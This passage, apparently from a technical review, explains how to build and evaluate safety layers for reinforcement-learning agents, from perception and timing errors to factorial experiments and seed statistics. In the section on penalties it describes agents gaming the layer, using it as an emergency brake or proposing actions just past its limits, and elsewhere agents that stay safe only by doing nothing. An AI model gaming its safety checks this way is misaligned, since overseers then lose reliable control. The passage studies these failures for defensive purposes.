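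When a classifier supplies the observation, $X$ is a set of labels. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) assigns allowed actions to each set and notes that the size of the shield grows exponentially with the number of labels. With 20 labels there are more than a million possible sets, so it can be better to compute the allowed actions only for sets that occur.

Delay has a similar effect. If the reported gap is 13 metres but the report is 0.2 seconds old, the real gap is 11 metres and the car can no longer brake in time. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) adds the worst-case delay to the safety game and tests the resulting shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, with pedestrians and crossing traffic. It also measures how much delay each state can tolerate. At a reported gap of 20 metres, the car has 7.5 metres to spare, so it can tolerate a delay of 0.75 seconds.

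An attacker can choose the worst possible error. Rober, Rose and How (2026) study this case in *GUARDIAN* (unrelated to the Atari system of the same name). Their filter assumes that an attacker can change each input value by at most a known amount. It uses neural-network verification, which calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's output, to find every state that the true observation could represent. If the proposed action is unsafe in any of these states, the filter executes the action with the best worst-case result.

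In a simulated taxiing task, a network estimated an aircraft's position from small runway images. An attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.021 steered the unfiltered aircraft off the runway, while the filtered one stayed on it. For about three metres of the route, the set of possible positions extended beyond the runway's edge. The filter then turned the aircraft back as sharply as it could, and all 100,000 sampled trajectories consistent with the observations stayed on the runway.

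In a second task, the system located itself by its distance from four landmarks. Under attack, a standard filter that trusted the estimate failed to keep the system safe. The new filter kept it safe, and was more cautious where the landmarks gave poor information. The guarantee requires a system that has a single control input or splits into parts that each have one. It also requires that the set of possible states not be too large, which the program has to check while it runs.

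If the DQN and the safety layer read the same image, one corrupted image can also cause errors in both. The *Seaquest* shield described earlier avoided this by reading the simulator's internal state, which a real vehicle does not have. Tests before deployment should therefore use the same sensors that the layer will use in service.

### Numerical error at the edge of the safe set

Projection often moves an action exactly to the edge of the safe set, where a rounding error can make it unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues suggest projecting the action to a point slightly inside the edge instead, with a margin that the agent could learn.

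Time steps cause a larger error. Suppose a barrier function limits a robot's speed towards a wall, in metres per second, to five times its distance from the wall in metres. At 0.4 metres, the robot may move at 2 metres per second. In continuous time, it would slow down as it approached and never reach the wall. But if it holds that speed for a step of 0.3 seconds, it travels 0.6 metres and hits the wall. With steps of 0.1 seconds, it never reaches the wall. *Exact-Safe MPPI* (2026) notes that its proof covers only the continuous-time system. In its experiments, smaller steps reduced the errors, and no executed trajectory left the safe set at 0.002 seconds per step. Its guarantee also requires the optimisation problem to have a solution at every step.

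*HJ-Gauss* (2026) estimates reachability values by random sampling and classifies states using a bound $E$ on the total error. A state counts as safe only if its estimated value is above $E$, and as unsafe only if the value is below $-E$. Any other state is undetermined. The probability that no unsafe state counts as safe is at least the chosen level. A safety layer should treat undetermined states as unsafe, so a larger $E$ makes it more cautious. Part of the error comes from sampling, and halving that part takes four times as many samples.

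The visible signs are solver failures, small violations at the boundary, and decisions that change when the program repeats a test with a smaller time step.

### Harm that the specification leaves out

A safety layer that checks only the gap to the vehicle ahead can still let the car cut in front of a vehicle behind it. If this causes a collision, the layer's log shows no failure because the layer worked as designed. Krasowski and colleagues observe that research uses a narrow range of specifications, mostly keeping a system stable or reaching a goal while avoiding a region. Real traffic also requires a car to wait at a red light and move off promptly when it turns green.

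The measured rate of violations depends on how a violation is defined. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a shield on robot arms controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements. The shield reduced the collision rate from 65.62 to 27.27 per cent. When the experimenters counted only episodes with recorded contact between robot and hazard, the rate fell from 53.85 to 13.17 per cent. The collision rate with the shield was therefore about twice as high under the first definition as under the second.

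Evaluators should measure harm independently of the layer's safety test. They should list the harmful events before looking at the layer's rules, count how often they occur in the real environment or a detailed simulator, and investigate every one that occurred even though all executed actions had passed the test.

### Excessive caution

An agent that stands still can satisfy a safety constraint. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that stays at the side of the road forever. Its violation count is zero, so the designer has to look at other metrics to notice the problem.

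Excessive caution often results from adding together margins that are each reasonable. At 30 metres per second, the corrected highway test requires a gap of 67.5 metres. Allowing 0.2 seconds for delay adds 6 metres, and an allowance for sensor error might add another 1.5, for a total of 75 metres. If other drivers leave only 45 metres, someone will soon move into the agent's gap. The agent then brakes to restore the gap, which makes room for another car.

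Merging several constraints into one can also shrink the safe set. Suppose a car could pass between two barriers with $h_1 = h_2 = 0.5$ metres of clearance on each side. The exact combined clearance is the smaller of the two, 0.5. Designers sometimes replace this minimum with a smooth formula that is easier to optimise:

$$h = -\ln\left(e^{-h_1} + e^{-h_2}\right)$$

Here the smooth minimum is −0.19, so the layer treats the opening as closed. *Exact-Safe MPPI* uses the exact minimum and shows that the smooth version can exclude the optimal safe route, but its experiments do not show how often this happens in practice.

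A shield can also leave the agent free to do nothing useful. Carr and colleagues' shields keep the agent out of states from which it could no longer be sure of reaching its goal. Carr and colleagues prove that the agent then reaches the goal with probability one if it keeps trying every allowed action, but there is no limit on how long this takes. In the evasion task, a shielded agent that acted at random reached the goal in only 8 per cent of episodes. A DQN that explores at random does keep trying every allowed action, but a purely greedy one may repeat the same harmless action forever.

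An agent can get stuck even without a safety layer. In another task from the same study, the agent earned 1,000 for crossing a grid, lost 1,000 if patrolling robots caught it, and lost 1 per step. Without a shield, it settled in a corner that the robots could not reach and received −100 per episode, while the best policy earned 991. If a shielded agent stands still, designers should therefore also test it in a simulator without the layer to see whether the layer is the cause.

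To check whether the test is too strict, the designer can run the blocked actions in a simulator and then switch to the safest available policy. If repeated runs produce no violations, the block was probably a false alarm. Learned tests also raise false alarms. The designer can tighten the bounds using data, compute the safe set more exactly, or tolerate a small risk. If the agent has enough permitted actions but makes no progress, the designer can require progress in the specification. *Follow the STARs* (2025) builds shields for such requirements, and Carr and colleagues note that a shield can also enforce a limit on the number of steps.

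### Whether safety has to cost performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, the 2025 paper mentioned earlier, challenges the common view that a layer must reduce performance. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states in which some policy can remain safe forever. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent in $\Omega^*$. For every state in this set, a perfect filter $\phi$ meets two conditions:

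$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ for every } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

The filter never executes an unsafe action and never changes a safe one, so the best return behind the filter equals the best safe return. Whatever the agent proposes, the executed behaviour is safe, so its return cannot exceed that of the best safe policy. Every safe policy also passes through the filter unchanged, so the agent can achieve that return. By the same theorem, if the learned policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return behind the filter, the executed policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe return.

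Training must start inside $\Omega^*$, rewards must be bounded, and the environment and filter must not change over time. The same filter must also run after training. The hardest condition to meet is that the filter must be permissive enough. The paper's abstract refers to a "sufficiently permissive" filter, but the proof assumes a perfect one. The argument would still work if the filter blocked some safe actions, as long as it allowed every action that at least one optimal safe policy needs, but a designer rarely knows in advance which actions those are.

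Krasowski and colleagues, by contrast, write that safety and performance often trade off, because a faster car arrives earlier but finds it harder to avoid collisions. The two positions are easier to compare if the loss has three parts:

$$V_{\text{free}} - V_{\text{agent}} = (V_{\text{free}} - V_{\text{safe}}) + (V_{\text{safe}} - V_{\text{layer}}) + (V_{\text{layer}} - V_{\text{agent}})$$

Suppose the best unrestricted policy earns a return of 12, the best safe policy 10, the best policy behind the actual layer 8, and the trained agent 7.5. The safety requirement itself lowers the return by 2, the layer's unnecessary strictness by another 2, and imperfect learning by 0.5. By the theorem, a perfect filter makes the second loss zero, and the third shrinks to zero if training converges. The theorem is consistent with the example of the faster car because that example involves the first loss,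 which the theorem does not affect.

The main disagreement is about how large the second part is with filters that people can build. The 2025 paper tested learned filters on a simulated car with more than 40 observed quantities, in one task with a goal and one with a circular route. One filter relied on a network's estimate of safety, while the other simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback. Over five training runs, agents with either filter matched or exceeded the final return of the same algorithm without a filter. The simulating filter allowed no violations, and its agent got a significantly higher return on the circular route. These results are good evidence that a filter need not be perfect. However, a fallback is easy to find in these tasks because the car is safe whenever it stops, unlike on a motorway, where stopping is dangerous.

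Other results show a substantial loss. In the gravity-well task described earlier, the agent behind the learned shield of Brorholt and colleagues earned less than half as much reward as the one behind a shield with the true probabilities. The robot-arm shield falls in between, with task success of 62.93 per cent without it and 61.38 per cent with it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment could not rule out a difference of more than 3 percentage points.

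A second disagreement concerns tolerated risk. The theorem requires a failure probability of exactly zero, and Heck and colleagues agree that a shield can then be safe without disturbing any safe agent. They prove that this is impossible for limits between zero and one. A designer could still avoid a loss by building a shield around one particular policy that meets the limit. But that shield would depend on the task, whereas the 2025 paper's filter can serve any task in the same environment.

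A simpler cause of some reported poor performance is that the policy was trained without its filter. In earlier control studies, such a policy kept proposing unsafe actions, so the system oscillated between the proposed action and the filter's correction. An agent trained with the filter in place can learn a better route, and the theorem covers only agents trained this way.

### Penalties that teach the wrong lesson

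Intervention penalties helped in the quadrotor benchmark but can make results worse in other settings. *Safety Filtering While Training* notes that a penalty alone does not enforce safety during training or maximise the true reward.

An agent can learn to rely on the safety layer if doing so earns more reward than the penalty removes. Suppose the layer can brake harder than the agent's own "brake" action. If the agent drives up to a slower vehicle and lets the layer brake at the last moment, it gains 3 in reward from the time saved and loses 2 to the penalty. It therefore learns to use its emergency system as an ordinary brake. If the penalty is proportional to the size of the correction, the agent loses even less by proposing actions just outside the limit. A cluster of interventions in the same situation, with the same proposed action, is a sign of this failure. Adding hard braking to the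 network's outputs helps here too, because the agent can then choose it directly and learn how much reward it loses by doing so.

The opposite problem occurs when the agent cannot predict the layer. Suppose the layer's test uses readings from a rear sensor that the Q-network does not receive, and the layer blocks 40 per cent of lane changes. A successful change is worth 1 more than staying in lane, and a blocked one incurs a penalty of 2. Proposing a change is worth $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.2$ on average, so the agent stops overtaking, even where the lane is free. With a penalty below 1.5, it would continue. Giving the network the mask as an input solves the problem at any penalty, because the agent can then propose a change only when the layer will allow it.

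Some masking designs penalise the agent for each action the mask removes, so the penalty depends on the state rather than on the action the agent chooses. If overtaking a lorry takes five steps with two blocked actions each, and the penalty is 0.5 per blocked action, the total penalty is 5. An agent that would gain 4 by overtaking therefore stays behind the lorry, although every step would have been safe. The intervention rate does not reveal this problem, but designers can detect it by training some agents without the penalty, then comparing the two groups' rewards before penalties and how often each group visits useful but restricted states.

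### Checks before deployment

The layer should stay on during these checks, except where noted, because an agent trained with it may be unsafe without it. If no alarm occurs in $n$ independent runs, the true alarm rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. After 10,000 runs without an alarm, the rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 in 10,000.

| Check | Quantity to log | Alarm |
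|---|---|---|
| Model | Transitions outside the model's predicted range | Any |
| Allowed actions | Steps on which no action passes | Any, for a test with a proof |
| Observations | Difference between measured and true state | Above the error bound in the test |
| Delay | Age of the observation when the action takes effect | Above the assumed worst case |
| Numerical error | Distance to the edge of the safe set, and solver failures | Distance below the error margin, or any failure without a fallback |
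| Specification | Harmful events after actions that all passed | Any |
| False alarms | Blocked actions that prove harmless in simulation | More than half |
| Progress | Time to complete the task | Above the slowest acceptable time |
| Penalty | Unpenalised reward of agents trained with and without the penalty | Lower with the penalty, by more than the variation between training runs |

The limit of one half for false alarms is a starting point, and a designer should lower it where unnecessary braking is dangerous. After a violation, the first five rows help locate the cause. If the model, observations, delay and arithmetic were all within their limits and an allowed action was available, then the specification probably omits a harm or the test itself contains an error.

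## Designing a test that separates the layer's effect from the network's

Once a safety layer works as intended, the designer can ask how much of the system's safety comes from it. To find out, the designer needs results for every combination of network and layer, and collision counts alone are not enough to interpret them.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Episodes per 100 in which a listed harm occurs in the environment | Safety of the whole system |
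| Unsafe proposals | Share of steps on which the agent's preferred action fails the safety test | Caution of the network |
| Intervention rate | Share of steps on which the layer changes the proposed action | Amount of work the layer does |
| Return | Sum of rewards, without intervention penalties | Performance |
| Task completion | Share of episodes in which the agent finishes its task in time | Detecting agents that are safe because they do nothing |

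When a replacement layer is on, the intervention rate is nearly the same as the rate of unsafe proposals. An agent without a layer has an intervention rate of zero whatever it proposes, so the program should run the safety test on that agent's proposals too and log the results without acting on them.

With a mask, the preferred action is the one with the highest Q-value before masking. The rate at which this action is disallowed can make a masked DQN look less safe than it is, because the network's outputs for disallowed actions are not directly trained. It is also useful to report the share of actions the mask removes at each step, which shows how often the agent enters restricted states.

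A high intervention rate can mean that the learned policy has little effect on the system's behaviour. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers that also choose how long to wait before the next command. When the waiting time was fixed on a pendulum task, the layer intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps, and the system effectively became a standard linear controller.

The evaluator should compute the return with the same formula for every agent, whatever reward it trained on. Task completion matters because two equally safe layers can differ greatly in usefulness. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, tested two shields on agents that moved at random on a small grid. Neither shield allowed a collision, but in one setting all the agents reached their targets in 5 per cent of runs with the stricter shield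 and 93 per cent with the other.

### Why the layer cannot judge itself

Suppose an unprotected DQN executes at least one action that fails the safety test in 30 of 100 episodes, and collides in 12. In 100 episodes with the safety layer, it executes no such action but still collides in one. The layer's measured effect therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts episodes with failed tests (30 to 0) or episodes with collisions (12 to 1).

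Counting every action that fails the layer's test as a violation includes false alarms in the unprotected agent's total. It also guarantees the layer a perfect score, since the layer never executes an action that its own test rejects. Even a layer that blocked actions at random would have no violations by this count.

A separate program should detect violations using the simulator's true positions. If the simulation continues after a crash, one collision can produce dozens of violating steps, so it is better to count episodes with at least one violation.

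### The factorial experiment

A factorial experiment runs each network with and without the layer. The numbers below are invented and show violations per 100 episodes. "On" means the layer was active in both training and testing.

| Network | Layer off | Layer on |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 12 | 1 |
| Dueling Double DQN | 8 | 1 |

Someone who tested only the plain DQN without the layer and the Dueling Double DQN with it would see a drop of 11, but couldn't tell how much of it came from the layer and how much from the network. Also testing the plain DQN with the layer and the Dueling Double DQN without it makes it possible to divide the drop between the two.

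Let $v_{n\ell}$ be the number of violations, where $n$ is 0 for the DQN and 1 for the Dueling Double DQN, and $\ell$ is 0 with the layer off and 1 with it on. The main effect of a factor is its effect averaged over both settings of the other factor. For the layer and the network, the reductions in violations are

$$E_{\text{layer}} = \frac{(v_{00} - v_{01}) + (v_{10} - v_{11})}{2} = \frac{11 + 7}{2} = 9$$

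$$E_{\text{network}} = \frac{(v_{00} - v_{10}) + (v_{01} - v_{11})}{2} = \frac{4 + 0}{2} = 2$$

The two main effects always add up to the total drop in violations, here 11. Each effect is an average over the two orders in which the designer could make the changes. If the designer adds the layer first, the layer removes 11 violations and the new network removes none. If the designer changes the network first, the new network removes 4 and the layer removes 7.

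The interaction measures how much the network's effect depends on the layer:

$$I = (v_{00} - v_{10}) - (v_{01} - v_{11}) = 4 - 0 = 4$$

Some textbooks divide the interaction by two, so a paper should state which formula it uses. An interaction of zero means that the new network prevents as many violations with the layer as without it.

The new network reduces violations by 4 per 100 episodes without the layer but has no measured effect on safety with it, which gives an interaction of 4. The average network effect of 2 describes neither case, so the separate effects are more useful to a designer who will always use the layer or who cannot use one.

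Removing one component at a time from a finished system tests only three of the four conditions. Kwon and colleagues report an average cost of 0.92 for their full method, 2.00 without the layer, and 1.75 without the extra training that shapes the network's internal representation. Calculating the interaction also requires the cost with both removed, which would be about 2.8 if the two effects add up and 3.8 if they multiply.

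The Dueling Double DQN changes both the target rule and the network structure. Separating the effects of these two changes from each other and from the layer's effect requires three factors with two levels each, which gives eight conditions. Ten training runs per condition makes 80 runs in total, but every run contributes to the estimate of each main effect, so each main effect compares 40 runs with the other 40.

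### Differences and ratios

Most of the interaction of 4 arises because the layer leaves few violations for the new network to prevent. Ratios make this clear. Without the layer, the new network cuts violations by a third, from 12 to 8. If it also cut them by a third with the layer, the last number would be 0.67 instead of 1. There would then be no interaction on a ratio scale, but the difference formula would still give $12 - 8 - 1 + 0.67 = 3.67$.

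It is hard to determine whether the true rate is 1 or 0.67 violations per 100 episodes, a difference of one violation in 300 episodes. A test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level would need nearly 12,000 episodes per condition, even if all training runs were equally safe.

The division of credit also changes on a ratio scale, where violations fall by a factor of 12 in total. The layer reduces them by a factor of 12 for one network and 8 for the other, a geometric average of 9.8. The network's factors are 1.5 and 1, a geometric average of 1.22. Multiplying the two averages gives the total reduction, $9.8 \times 1.22 \approx 12$. Measured in logarithms, the layer accounts for 92 per cent of the improvement, compared with 9/11, or 82 per cent, on the difference scale.

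Differences are better for estimating how many collisions a change prevents, while ratios are better for judging whether the network works the same way behind the layer. Researchers should choose the main scale in the experiment's plan, because otherwise they could pick whichever looks more favourable.

### The floor effect

If the layer removed every violation, the right-hand column of the table would contain two zeros. The new network could not show a safety benefit behind the layer because violations cannot fall below zero, a problem known as a floor effect. Its effect there would be zero however well or badly it had learned, and the interaction would equal its effect without the layer.

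Ratios don't help here, because zero divided by zero is undefined. Adding a small constant to every count makes the calculation possible, but the result then depends on the constant.

Even with a perfect layer, a better network can need fewer interventions or earn a higher return. Suppose the layer intervenes on 6 per cent of steps for the DQN, which earns a return of 70, and on 2 per cent for the Dueling Double DQN, which earns 78. The Dueling Double DQN then proposes fewer unsafe actions without performing worse. If its return were only 40, the lower intervention rate might only reflect overly cautious driving.

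Another way to avoid a floor effect is to test the system under conditions that the layer does not fully cover. For the highway agent, the vehicles ahead could brake at 6 metres per second squared when the layer's model assumes at most 4. Collisions would reappear, and the two networks' collision rates might differ again. This test is also closer to the practical reason for wanting a cautious network, which is that the layer may fail. Its results should be kept separate from those in ordinary traffic.

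### Blocking and learned caution

A layer can prevent violations by blocking actions at run time, or it can change what the network learns. To separate these effects, the designer trains agents with and without the layer, then tests each agent with the layer on and off.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, used this design for 880 agents trained with PPO or SAC to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. "Run time assurance" is their term for a layer that corrects unsafe actions. After training, they froze each network and tested it 100 times with and without the layer. They called an agent dependent if its return and success rate fell sharply without the layer. Dependence varied even between agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices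 in a training run.

The next table is also invented. It gives violations per 100 episodes for one network and shows two possible outcomes of training with the layer.

| Training | Tested without layer | Tested with layer |
|---|---|---|
| Without layer | 8 | 1 |
| With layer, cautious outcome | 3 | 1 |
| With layer, dependent outcome | 20 | 1 |

Let $w_{te}$ be the number of violations, where $t$ and $e$ are 1 if the layer was on during training and testing respectively. The total improvement then has two parts:

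$$w_{00} - w_{11} = (w_{00} - w_{10}) + (w_{10} - w_{11})$$

The term $w_{00} - w_{10}$ is learned caution, and $w_{10} - w_{11}$ is the effect of blocking at run time. In the cautious outcome, the improvement of 7 consists of 5 from learned caution and 2 from blocking. In the dependent outcome, it consists of $-12$ from learned caution and 19 from blocking, so training with the layer made the network itself more dangerous, but blocking more than made up for it. An experiment that always used the same layer setting in training and testing could not distinguish these outcomes.

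Adding the layer only after training also gives 1 violation in this example, so training with the layer brings no extra safety as long as the layer stays on. Training with it may still improve the return, as it did for Yun and colleagues' quadrotor.

Testing a masked DQN without its layer lets the agent choose actions whose Q-values were never trained, so violations may rise sharply even if the agent has learned to avoid dangerous situations. The share of actions disallowed at each step can reveal this learned avoidance, because an agent that stays away from danger rarely enters states where the mask removes many actions.

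The network's weights must also stay fixed during the test. Carr and colleagues instead let their agents keep learning while they switched the shield off, either suddenly or gradually. This is a realistic way to phase out a shield, but the later violations depend on both what the agents learned with the shield on and what they learned afterwards.

The two factorial designs can be combined with little extra work. Two networks, each trained with and without the layer, make four groups of agents. Testing every agent with and without the layer then gives eight sets of results without any further training.

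### Control conditions

The simplest control is a random policy behind the layer. If the random policy has as few violations as the trained network, the training was not necessary for that level of safety. This control can also show how much of the task the layer solves. In Yang and Yoshida's grid experiment, random agents reached their targets in 27 per cent of runs without a shield and 93 per cent behind the more permissive shield, so a 93 per cent success rate behind that shield would not have shown that a trained agent had learned anything.

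A random policy may not be the hardest test. On a highway, it may brake so often that it never closes in on another car at high speed, whereas a reward-seeking DQN will. If a complete model is available, a program can calculate the worst case over all policies. Yang and Yoshida did this with the probabilistic model checker PRISM for two agents that could not see. They found that the collision probability was zero whichever allowed actions the agents chose.

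Another control is a mask that removes as many actions at each step as the layer's safety test would, but picks them at random. It restricts the agent by the same amount without using any information about which actions are dangerous. If violations fall just as much with this mask as with the layer, the safety test's choice of actions does not explain the reduction.

On the highway, a more informative second version blocks accelerating as often as the layer does, but at random moments. Suppose the DQN has 12 violations without a layer, 9 with this random mask and 1 with the real layer. Slower driving alone then explains 3 of the 11 violations prevented, and the other 8 depend on blocking at the right time. For a replacement layer, the equivalent test brakes at random on the same share of steps. Because the agent visits different states under each mask, the designer has to check the achieved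 rate and adjust it to match the layer's.

If the layer penalises interventions, switching it off also removes the penalty, so a further control keeps a penalty and removes only the blocking. The program runs the safety test, subtracts the penalty from the reward if the action fails, and executes the action anyway. A simpler version penalises actual violations. Hamilton and colleagues tested this version, and its agents were consistently among the best when tested without a layer.

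The layer may also help because it uses information that the network lacks. To test this, the designer gives the network the mask as four extra inputs but lets it execute any action. Carr and colleagues used such a control, giving agents the set of states they might currently be in, which their shield also used. They tested all four combinations of with and without this information and with and without the shield. Agents with the information but no shield still made unsafe choices. If a highway layer reads a rear sensor, the unprotected network should receive that sensor's data in at least one condition.

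A final condition applies the layer at execution but leaves the bootstrap target unrestricted, as in the ablation by Cai and colleagues. This separates the effect of blocking actions from the effect of learning better values.

### Equal conditions for every agent

Comparisons of safe and ordinary agents can be unfair in ways that don't show up in a table of results. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier studies, they found that some gave only the safe agents easier starting states, some required the unprotected agents to learn how to recover from a crash, and some tuned only the safe method. After they corrected for these problems, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

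Every condition should therefore use the same starting states and the same rules for ending episodes, including any time limit. If the layer needs episodes to start in its safe set, the unprotected agents should start there too. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) show in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that a short time limit can make a learner look both better and more consistent, because it cuts off the episodes in which the agent gets stuck.

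The agents with and without the shield should train for the same number of steps rather than the same number of episodes. In a maze with traps, Carr and colleagues found that a random agent crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the goal after about 47. At those lengths, 5,000 episodes provide 60,000 steps without the shield and 235,000 with it, so the shielded agent would have almost four times as much data.

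The designer should also try as many settings for the DQN without the layer as for the DQN with it. Patterson and colleagues describe a case where a DQN with settings from another task performed much worse than a new algorithm, but caught up once they tuned it for the task. They recommend testing at least the same number of settings for every algorithm. If the designer tries four learning rates and three risk limits for the layer, that makes 12 combinations, so the DQN without the layer should also get 12, perhaps from four learning rates and three exploration schedules.

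The rule for selecting settings must also be the same for every condition. If the designer picks the settings with the highest return, the unprotected agent may end up reckless, because it has no layer to prevent reckless settings from causing collisions. A fairer rule might choose the setting with the highest return among those with at most 5 violations per 100 episodes. If no setting qualifies for some condition, that result is worth reporting.

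Using identical settings in every condition isolates the factors more cleanly, but it can favour the agent the settings were originally chosen for. Hamilton and colleagues mention that the reward values in their docking tasks were chosen with PPO in mind, which may partly explain why SAC struggled. Running the test with both shared and separately tuned settings shows whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

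Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, warn that the best settings can depend strongly on the random seeds used for tuning. They recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing. Otherwise, the chosen settings may score well partly by luck, which would inflate the reported performance.

Networks can also differ in size. A DQN with 27 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 neurons and four outputs has 20,612 parameters. A Dueling version that gives each stream its own second layer of 128 neurons has 37,253, or 81 per cent more, so a safety gain could come from the extra capacity. With 65 neurons in each stream's layer, the count falls to 20,684, close to the original. Where an exact match is impossible, Patterson and colleagues suggest testing one of the networks in several sizes, or deliberately giving the new method the smaller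 network, which makes a win for that method stronger evidence.

### Random seeds as the unit of analysis

Suppose a designer trains ten agents and tests each for 100 episodes, with 10 violations in total. Each agent may have committed one violation, or one agent may have committed all ten. An analysis that treats the 1,000 episodes as independent gives the same 95 per cent confidence interval for the violation rate in both cases, about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, even though in the second case one training run in ten produced a dangerous agent.

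To draw conclusions about a training method, the designer should compute one violation rate per training run and analyse those rates. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies the same principle to language models, noting that 200 test questions are not 200 independent training seeds. In the second case above, nine of the ten runs have a rate of zero and one has a rate of 10 per cent. A bootstrap interval for the average rate, calculated by repeatedly drawing ten of these rates with replacement and averaging them, runs from 0 to 3 per cent.

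Ten runs can easily miss rare failures. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5 per cent of DQN runs on a simple navigation task ended very badly. At that rate, ten runs have a 60 per cent chance of including no such failure, which makes the interval narrow and misleading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow with only three runs.

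Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the scores before averaging, because it is less sensitive to outliers. Patterson and colleagues consider it useful across many games but object that it can hide rare catastrophic runs. Their objection is decisive for safety, because with 20 training runs the interquartile mean would drop the five most dangerous agents. A safety study should report the ordinary mean, the worst run and preferably every run.

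A single checkpoint, or saved copy of a network, can be unrepresentative too. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the returns of two DQN variants still fluctuated considerably between checkpoints at the end of training. Averaging results over the last few checkpoints of each run reduces this noise. Picking the checkpoint with the fewest violations and reporting that same count would make the agent look safer than it is.

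### How many training runs

The number of runs per condition needed to detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two conditions is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\, \sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. For a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detection, $(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2$ is about 7.85. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to the training of language models. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a gain of 5 points needs 16 runs per condition and a gain of 2 points needs about 99.

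If the violations in the invented factorial example also vary by 5 per 100 episodes between runs, 4 runs per condition are enough to detect the layer's effect of 11 on the plain DQN. Detecting the network's effect of 4 takes 25 runs per condition. Detecting an interaction of 4 takes about 50 if all four conditions vary equally, because the estimate combines the errors of four averages instead of two. Results vary less behind a strong layer, so fewer runs may be enough there. An experiment with five runs per condition can therefore show that the layer works but provide almost no information about the network's effect.

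Using the same seeds in every condition can reduce the number of runs needed. If one seed produces unusually heavy traffic, both networks face it, so it affects the difference between their results less. When results in two conditions each have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the required number of runs. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) argues that shared seeds can have the same benefit in simulations where agents learn, because they reproduce the same random events under different algorithms.

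Pairing can fail without any visible error. Patterson and colleagues describe a program that uses one random number generator for everything. Initializing a larger network uses more random numbers, so the environment starts from a different state even though the seed is the same. A Dueling network with extra weights would cause this problem. Giving the environment its own generator prevents it.

The analysis then uses the differences within each seed. Suppose the Dueling Double DQN has on average 4 fewer violations than the DQN, and these differences have a standard deviation of 6. With ten seeds, the 95 per cent interval is $4 \pm 2.26 \times 6/\sqrt{10}$, or from −0.3 to 8.3. With 30 seeds, it is from 1.8 to 6.2. The interaction needs its own interval, which the designer can calculate by applying the formula for $I$ to each seed.

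To support a claim that two networks are equally safe, the whole interval has to lie within a margin that the designer considers negligible and chose beforehand. It is not enough for the interval to include zero. The first of these intervals does, but it is also compatible with 8 fewer violations per 100 episodes.

Testing many variants raises the chance of a false discovery. If five networks are each compared with the DQN at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false discovery can reach 25 per cent. The Bonferroni correction, which Patterson and colleagues describe as the simplest solution, tests each comparison at 1 per cent. Choosing a single main comparison in advance requires fewer runs.

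### What zero violations can show

If an agent completes 300 independent episodes without a violation, the $3/n$ rule from the deployment checks gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on its true violation rate, with 95 per cent confidence. This is because an agent with a 1 per cent violation rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance of completing all 300 episodes without a violation ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$).

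This bound applies to the tested agent and does not show that the next training run will produce an equally safe one. If ten training runs all produce agents that pass, up to 26 per cent of future runs could still produce agents that fail, at the same confidence level. Even with 50 training seeds, *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* gives a 95 per cent interval extending to 7.1 per cent for the rate of an outcome that none of the seeds showed.

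Comparisons based on rare events are weaker still. Suppose one system has three violations in 300 episodes and another has none. If both were equally safe, all three violations would fall on the same system about 25 per cent of the time, so this result is poor evidence of a difference.

Running more episodes is the most direct remedy, and in simulation it usually takes much less computation than more training runs. The designer can also start episodes in dangerous situations, for example 25 metres behind a slower vehicle with no free lane. This produces more violations per episode and makes differences easier to detect, but the violation rates do not apply to ordinary driving.

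### Reporting checklist

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Main comparison | The hypothesis, measure and scale chosen before the experiment |
| Violations | Their definition and the program or person that detected them |
| Layer | Safety test, type of intervention, recorded action, penalty and target rule |
| Networks | Target rule, structure, inputs and number of parameters |
| Environment | Starting states, episode endings and time limit in each condition |
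| Training | Steps and episodes per condition |
| Tuning | Number of settings tried per condition, selection rule and separate seeds |
| Factorial results | All five measures for every network, with the layer off and on |
| Effects | Separate effects, main effects and interaction, with the formula |
| Training and testing | Results of each trained agent with the layer off and on, with fixed weights |
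| Controls | Random policy behind the layer, random mask, penalty only and information only, or a reason for leaving one out |
| Seeds | Number of training runs, pairing method, result of every run and the worst run |
| Uncertainty | An interval for each difference, with training runs as the unit |
| Zero counts | Number of episodes and agents, with an upper bound for each |

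## What published comparisons show

Published studies have run parts of the factorial experiment described in the previous section. Some apply the same layer to different learning algorithms, while others test a single network with and without a layer or remove the layer after training.

### One layer around two learners

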